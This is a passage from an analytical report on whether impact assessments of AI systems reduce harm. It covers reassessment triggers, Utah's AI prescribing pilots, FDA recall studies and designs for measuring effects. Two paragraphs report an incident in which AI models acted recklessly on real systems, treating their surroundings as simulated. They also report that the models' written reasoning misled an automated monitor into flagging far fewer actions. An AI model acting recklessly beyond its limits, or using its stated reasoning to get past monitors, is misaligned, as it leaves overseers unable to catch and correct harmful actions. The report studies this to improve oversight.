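An assessor can't list every task an agent might get, but can list what it has access to. If an agent can read claimants' files and draft letters but can't send them or change payments, the harm it can do is limited, whatever it is told to do. The agency could reassess the agent whenever it gets a new permission. But the limits have to hold in practice, and the agency could be wrong about them, as Anthropic was when it believed its models were offline.

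### Deciding when to reassess

Rules can require reassessment on a schedule, after a change, or both. Colorado's 2024 law, as enacted, required both. A schedule is needed to catch slow changes like Barcelona's, where no single event would have prompted a reassessment.

The longer an agency waits between checks, the more people a fault can harm before anyone finds it. Suppose a fault appears at a random time and causes 40 wrongful refusals a month, and the agency's checks always find it. The fault will harm an average of 240 people if the agency checks once a year, and 20 if it checks monthly.

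Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If an agency tests one figure each month at the 5 per cent significance level and nothing has changed, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one alarm in a year. If it acts only after two alarms in a row, the chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 3 per cent, but a real fault continues for at least another month. That delay may be acceptable for a library booking tool but not for a system that can stop someone's rent payment.

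An agency should choose its triggers before launch, while it has less reason to excuse a bad result. They could include:

| Change | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Staff start to defer to the system or ignore it | Officials overrule it much more or less often than expected |
| Different people apply | The share of applicants flagged, or the mix of applicants, differs from the test data |
| The vendor updates the model | Any new version |
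| The use widens | A new office, type of decision or source of data |
| An agent can do more | A new tool or permission |

Amsterdam could have set a limit on the number of flags, based on how many people its caseworkers used to send to investigators. The model might have exceeded that limit within weeks, before it had scored 1,600 people.

### Monitoring and incident reports

These triggers work only if someone collects the figures. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release, but as Galdón-Clavell points out, the deployer holds much of the necessary data. TalentClue's vendor, for example, can't see why an analyst in Barcelona rejected someone. A provider needs contracts that entitle it to this information, and the deployer needs the provider's test results to know what counts as unusual.

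Monitoring is also more informative if the agency keeps something to compare the system with. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. If the city had left a random fifth of applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether both methods became less fair at the same time, which would suggest that the applicants had changed and not just the model.

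Automated monitors can be misled by a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews records of its models' work would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50 per cent. A manager who reads officials' reasons for refusing benefits, but never the case files, could be misled in the same way.

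Incident reports can help other organisations look for the same fault, but someone has to notice the incident first. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the relevant ones, so the company widened the search to about 481 million. People harmed by a benefits model may not know that a model was involved, so an agency should examine successful appeals as well as complaints for signs of a common cause.

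Early reports can also be wrong about the cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly referred to their surroundings as a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Incident-reporting rules should require the basic facts quickly and a fuller explanation later, because an organisation that has to explain everything at once may delay its report or guess.

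### Utah's staged release

A staged release starts with few people and close supervision, and relaxes the supervision as evidence builds. Utah uses this approach for AI that prescribes medicine. Its Department of Commerce presents the 12-month trials as a way to gather data on real effects before the state permanently changes its laws.

In October 2026 a trial began with Nolla Health, whose AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. The trial has three stages of physician review, which Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The last column uses the rule of three to give the highest error rate that would still be plausible if physicians had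 found no errors by the end of the stage.

| Stage | What physicians do | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The early stages should reveal common mistakes, and in the first stage a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. Rare mistakes could easily be missed. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be a 61 per cent chance that the first 500 patients included no such case. That risk is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a drug that could kill someone at the wrong dose. A physician who checks a prescription when the AI writes it also can't see how the patient's skin will react three weeks later, so the trial needs to follow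 up with patients.

An earlier Utah trial, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting each class separately is sensible, because the AI could handle blood pressure tablets well but diabetes medicine badly. But with a 10 per cent sample, an average of nine wrong renewals would go unchecked before a physician reviewed one.

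Moving to the next stage should depend on the AI's error rate as well as the number of patients treated. If physicians had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, letting the AI prescribe without prior approval would be reckless. A good plan would set a maximum error rate for moving forward and another above which the system returns to closer supervision. It would also test the reviewers, perhaps by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, since a physician who has approved 90 good ones may stop reading carefully.

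Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses some of the other problems that appear late. The company can't use its legal exemption for any service outside its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change to that proposal, which makes it harder for the use to widen unnoticed. The company also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, so a patient who gets the wrong treatment can still seek compensation.

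Systems that are closely supervised after launch still need scrutiny beforehand. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and they strongly recommended suspending the trial, which had been running since January. Amsterdam's city council similarly complained that officials had told it about Smart Check only in the month they planned to start the pilot. If Utah had consulted the medical board earlier, its members could have suggested which drugs needed more than 250 checked renewals before the AI renewed any prescription on its own.

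## Whether assessments reduce harm

An assessment reduces harm if people suffer fewer or milder harms than the system would have caused without the assessment. The Government of Canada has roughly this goal for its directive, whose expected results include reducing "negative outcomes". Counting completed assessments, or the changes that followed them, isn't enough to show that harm fell, because a team can change a system without helping anyone.

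### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can run the same system on the same people both with and without an assessment, so researchers have to compare different systems or different periods. These comparisons can go wrong in several ways.

A study of working systems would miss the harm prevented by cancellations. For example, Smart Check would probably have wrongly flagged some people in 2024 if Amsterdam hadn't scrapped it. A cancellation prevents less harm than the system would have done, because the agency still has to make the decisions another way. If a model would have wrongly refused 300 people a year and caseworkers wrongly refuse 250, cancelling the model reduces wrongful refusals by 50 a year.

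Careful organisations are more likely to assess their systems. Suppose 100 careful agencies each wrongly refuse 20 people a year, 100 careless ones each refuse 60, and assessments change neither number. If 80 of the careful agencies and 20 of the careless ones carry out assessments, the agencies that assess average 28 wrongful refusals and the others average 52. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that assessments had cut harm by almost half.

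Risk tiers create the opposite error because they require assessments for the most dangerous systems. A well-assessed tool for reading cancer scans may therefore injure more people than an unassessed tool for booking meetings.

Reports of harm are unreliable too, partly because assessments can change how many people complain. Suppose an assessment leads an agency to improve its model and open a complaints line. Wrongful refusals fall from 1,000 to 800, but the share that people report rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The agency's recorded cases would rise from 50 to 80.

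### From an assessment to an averted harm

An assessment requirement averts a harm only if it covers the system, the assessors find the harm, someone acts on the finding, and the fix works. The share of harm averted is therefore:

share averted = covered × found × acted on × fixed

Each factor is a share of the harm left after the previous step. The figures below are invented and start with 1,000 people whom a country's AI systems would harm without assessments.

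| Step | Share | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the system and the organisation complies | 0.6 | 600 |
| Assessors find the harm | 0.5 | 300 |
| Someone acts on the finding | 0.5 | 150 |
| The fix works | 0.7 | 105 |

The requirement spares 105 people, or about 10 per cent, even though every step has a success rate of at least 0.5. The share of people spared can never exceed the success rate of the weakest step, and improving a weak step helps more than improving a strong one by the same amount. Raising the share of harms found from 0.5 to 0.6 would spare 126 people, while raising the success rate of fixes from 0.7 to 0.8 would spare 120.

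The share of AI systems that are assessed is uncertain, and so is how often developers act on the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that public organisations had assessed the risks of fewer than half their AI systems, though the unassessed ones included harmless office tools. In Stanford's scheme, somewhere between 37 and 58 per cent of lead researchers said the review had influenced their design.

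Finding the harm looks like the weakest step. Medical reviewers caught 29 per cent of the major errors planted in a paper, and some harms of AI systems arise only once staff start using the systems. If the table used 0.29 instead of 0.5, the requirement would avert only 6 per cent of the harm. A medical paper is a poor proxy for an AI system, so the 6 per cent is only a rough estimate.

There is less evidence about whether fixes work than about any other step. Amsterdam's correction for one bias worked in testing, but the opposite bias appeared in the pilot.

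### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have compared harm before and after an AI assessment requirement took effect, or between places with and without one. Most research addresses the easier question of whether people can use tools for building AI more responsibly. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 of these tools, including checklists, fairness software and audit procedures. Most of the evaluations tested usability, typically with a few participants in a laboratory setting. Such tests don't show whether a tool changes what a team builds, because a team could find a checklist clear and pleasant to use and still build the system it had planned.

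Berman and colleagues want evaluations to test whether a tool causes the changes it is meant to. They point to education, where the US government set up the What Works Clearinghouse to judge the quality of studies on new curricula and teaching methods. There is no equivalent for AI assessments. Privacy impact assessments are older, but there is also little evidence that they work.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) offers some theoretical support for outside scrutiny. Its economic model predicts that companies more exposed to independent audits do more to prevent harm and cause less of it, provided they were doing too little to begin with. Because the prediction concerns independent audits, it offers little support for an assessment that a deployer writes about itself.

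### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best outcome data on AI comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a forward-looking trial on patients. Some manufacturers do clinical testing anyway, so researchers can check whether tested devices are recalled less often.

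Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, some of which were recalled more than once. Of these recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

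Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. But devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with devices from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press publicly traded companies to launch quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and monitor them better, so their higher odds of a recall may partly reflect a greater chance of finding faults.

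In a second analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. The last column of the table gives their estimate for one typical device, a North American radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

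| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled. For the typical device, the risk was only about 1.3 times as high, and the estimates were very uncertain, ranging from 1.2 to 12.7 per cent with a study and from 1.6 to 16.8 per cent without one. Ren and colleagues report that missing information about studies is associated with a higher risk of recall, but they count a risk as higher if their model gives at least an 80 per cent probability that it is, and many researchers would ask for stronger evidence.

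One reason for the smaller gap is that hardware can break. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. This difference alone would produce the threefold gap if 57 per cent of the devices without a clinical study contained hardware, compared with 5 per cent of those with one. A split that uneven seems unlikely, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap.

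The adjusted figure may also be too low, because it controls for safety problems that people reported after launch. If skipping a clinical study lets a fault through, and the fault leads to reports and then to a recall, controlling for the reports removes part of the effect of skipping the study. The statistical method also shrinks weak effects towards zero. The true effect could plausibly lie between the two estimates.

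Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a manufacturer may correct a fault before it hurts anyone, and a harmful device may stay on sale because nobody notices the problem. The two teams counted 60 and 43 recalled devices at dates about three months apart, so the result probably also depends on how researchers match recalls to products.

Clinical testing is only one part of an assessment, and a reported study may not be a rigorous test. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and only four of the 13 included details of the study's design. The most frequently reported problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Software changes also contribute to many recalls. A clinical study before launch might not reveal either problem,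 but an assessment of how a particular hospital would use and update the device could.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its reviews

The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes, much as AI rules sort systems into tiers, and it sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the reclassified devices with similar ones whose class stayed the same. Most of the devices don't involve AI, but the comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a higher tier makes products safer.

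For the 12 device types that moved from the top class to the middle one, serious incidents did not change consistently, although the preferred estimate suggested more hospitalisations. The lowest class requires little more than registering the factory. For types that moved there from the middle class, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to the comparison devices, which suggests that lighter review made those products safer.

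Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection against injury claims, which they lost when the review requirement ended. Large companies, which have more to lose in court than small ones that could go bankrupt, improved safety most. When the FDA relaxed its rules in 2015 for devices that had no such protection, safety didn't change.

The size of the fall is open to doubt. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler points out that the FDA's incident database grew during the same period. It began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, shortly before many of the devices changed class. The earlier years have so few reports that it is hard to tell whether the two groups of devices followed similar trends before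 the change. Rogers replies that companies face strict enforcement if they fail to report serious incidents, and that better reporting can't easily explain why the 2015 change had no effect.

The result also applies mainly to old, well-understood products. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from the top class to the middle one makes it less safe until the type is about 30 years old. For a move from the middle class to the bottom one, the age is about 63. Few AI systems are close to either age. The study is therefore a better argument for eventually relaxing the duties on familiar systems than for leaving new ones unassessed.

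### The record of environmental assessment

Environmental assessments have existed for more than half a century, so researchers have had time to compare the assessments' forecasts with what happened. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a UK study from 2000, checked 865 predictions using site visits, interviews and documents. Researchers had already done similar audits in the US and Australia.

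| Country and year of publication | What the audit checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1987 | 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements | 30% clearly close to what happened; almost as many accurate mainly because they were vague |
| Australia, 1991 | Numerical predictions that someone could test | Average accuracy of 44%, where a perfect prediction scores 100% |
| UK, 2000 | 865 predictions from 28 projects | 56% checkable; 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate |

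The 79 per cent figure excludes predictions that nobody could check, mostly because they were vague or the data was missing. Of all 865 predictions, 44 per cent turned out to be accurate or nearly so. In Australia, predictions were less accurate when the damage was worse than expected (33 per cent) than when it was as bad as expected or milder (53 per cent), which is a problem because people most need reliable assessments for the worst outcomes.

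AI assessors could avoid vagueness by writing forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. "Older claimants may be affected" is true of almost any benefits system, so an assessor could instead write that "the model will flag no more than 4 per cent of honest claimants over 55 in its first six months."

The audits' findings on overlooked harms are more encouraging. The UK team found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, and the US audit also found few. If AI assessors did as well, finding harms would be the strongest of the four steps rather than the weakest. But roads and quarries cause familiar kinds of damage, and auditors can easily miss an unpredicted impact because nobody has been measuring it.

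A developer can correctly predict that a road will destroy a pond and still build the road, so accurate forecasts don't reduce harm by themselves. Evidence from Denmark suggests that assessments change projects. In one evaluation, developers modified about half the projects before formally applying, and more than 90 per cent changed during the formal process. Most of these changes were minor, and some might have happened under ordinary planning rules.

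Even in the US, where environmental impact assessments began, the records are poor. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that government-wide figures on the number and type of most environmental analyses were not readily available. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal published by AASHTO, says there is little or no information on how accurate the predictions are. AASHTO represents state transport departments, which have to write many of these assessments. Governments that want better evidence on AI assessments should collect it from the start, because decades of environmental assessments didn't produce it automatically.

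### Delay, money and false reassurance

Assessments can also do harm. In Denmark, approval for projects that need an environmental assessment takes an average of 18 to 42 months for onshore wind turbines and 16 to 36 months for solar installations, according to Water4All (2026), a European research partnership. The assessment may not cause all of that time, but delaying a wind farm usually means burning more fossil fuel.

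Canada's one to three months for peer review is much shorter, but even a short delay matters if the system would help people. The hypothetical benefits model has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that leads to 500 wrongful refusals, or 50 on average. If assessors find half of such harms, someone acts on half of those findings, and 70 per cent of fixes work, the assessment averts 17.5 per cent of the harm and spares about nine people. But if a sound version of the model would save ten people a month from caseworkers' mistakes, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, a three-month delay would leave an average of 27 people without a fair decision, three times as many as the assessment spares. An agency can avoid most of this loss by having reviewers work while the team is still building and testing the system.

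The financial case is less certain at the same 17.5 per cent. If each wrongful refusal costs the claimant €2,000, the assessment averts an expected loss of €17,500. The Commission estimated in 2021 that a full set of duties would cost €14,000 to €22,500 in the first year, so the averted loss might or might not exceed the cost.

Stricter rules can cost much more. Rogers cites a survey in which medical device companies said the 510(k) route took ten months and cost $24 million on average, while the strictest route cost $75 million. The companies were mostly young ones reporting their own costs, and they had some reason to exaggerate. But when device types moved from the top regulatory class to the middle one, patents and new product submissions rose by at least 140 per cent. Small and inexperienced firms responded most, which suggests that the stricter process had kept useful products off the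 market.

Some abandoned AI systems would have been useful. A team may drop a project because it can't afford the assessment, or because a reviewer's objection frightens a manager who would be blamed for a scandal but not for lost benefits. These losses are as hard to count as averted harms because neither leaves a victim who can complain.

False reassurance is the most worrying drawback of assessments because it can outweigh the improvements they bring. Suppose a benefits model wrongly flags 1,000 honest claimants a year and officials spot 90 per cent of the mistakes, which leaves 100 wrongful refusals. An assessment leads to a better model that wrongly flags only 800. If the experts' approval then makes officials less careful, and they spot only 85 per cent of the mistakes, wrongful refusals rise to 120. A drop from 90 to 87.5 per cent would be enough to cancel the benefit of the better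 model.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI assessments. The FDA's experience suggests that companies can relax as well. Large manufacturers improved safety after they lost the legal protection that came with official clearance. A law that requires assessments could reduce this risk by stating that a completed assessment is no defence against a claim from someone the system has harmed.

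### Studies that could measure the effect

Any good study needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on complaints. For a benefits system, experienced staff could re-examine a random sample of decisions every month without knowing whether anyone had assessed the system. To avoid the problem Fiedler found in the FDA data, agencies would have to start these reviews before the assessment requirement takes effect and use the same method throughout.

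#### Phased introduction

A government with 40 departments could require 20 of them, chosen by lottery, to assess their systems this year and the other 20 to do so next year. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar apart from the assessments.

Researchers can sometimes get nearly as good evidence without a lottery. India's 2006 reform gave states responsibility for the environmental assessment of some polluting activities and left others with the central government. Lovo (2014) used this difference to study decentralisation, but measured how many polluting firms started up, not how much harm they did. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) studies US state laws on AI-generated campaign material by comparing candidates in the same state before and after a law, while allowing for changes that affected every state in the same year. It counts a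 candidate as regulated only if the law was in force by election day. A study of assessments would need to check dates just as carefully, because a system launched before assessments were required may never have had one.

The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment offers a comparison of this kind, because from December 2027 it will be compulsory for city councils but not for most supermarkets that use the same hiring software. Suppose councils wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants before the rule and 7 per cent afterwards, while supermarkets go from 11 to 10 per cent. The estimated effect is:

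(7 − 10) − (10 − 11) = −2 percentage points

Subtracting the supermarkets' change removes improvements that everyone got, such as better software. The estimate is right only if councils and supermarkets would have changed by the same amount without the rule. To check that, researchers need several measurements from before the rule takes effect, and they have about a year left to collect them.

#### Random assignment of reviewers

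A central body could assign reviewers to a randomly chosen half of new systems and let departments choose their own reviewers for the rest. The Gujarat trial did something similar with pollution auditors, and it measured both pollution and the honesty of the reports. A trial of AI assessments should also measure what happens to the people a system is used on.

The main obstacle is the number of systems. Suppose 20 per cent of systems with a department-chosen reviewer go on to cause serious harm, and assigned reviewers would cut that to 10 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs:

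n = 2.8² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.10² = 196 systems

Canada had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, too few for it to run this trial alone, but several countries could pool their results. Researchers might also need fewer systems if they measured each system's rate of wrongful decisions, which gives more information than recording only whether the system caused serious harm.

#### Comparison around a cut-off

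In Canada, the line between Levels II and III falls between scores of 50 and 51 per cent. Two systems with those scores are probably almost equally dangerous, so if systems just above the line caused less harm than systems just below it, that would suggest that the extra duties at Level III work. It would not show whether they work for systems far from the line.

This design fails if teams adjust their answers to stay below the cut-off, because the systems just below it would then tend to belong to less scrupulous teams. It also needs many systems near the cut-off. Rogers rejected the same approach for medical devices because too few device types were close enough to the FDA's cut-off.

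Canada could solve both problems with a lottery near the Level III threshold, in which half of all systems scoring between 45 and 55 per cent would be drawn to receive the Level III duties. A team that lowered its score by two points would usually gain nothing, and the wider band would include more systems. Some systems at 54 per cent would have fewer safeguards than they do now, but some at 46 per cent would have more.

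#### Silent runs of cancelled systems

An agency that cancels a finished system could keep running it in a silent trial for another six months. Experienced staff would recheck a random sample of cases and estimate how many honest people the system would have flagged. Comparing that estimate with the same figure for the existing process would show whether the cancellation prevented harm or blocked an improvement. The agency would need a lawful reason to keep processing people's data for a system it has dropped, and it should delete the scores afterwards.
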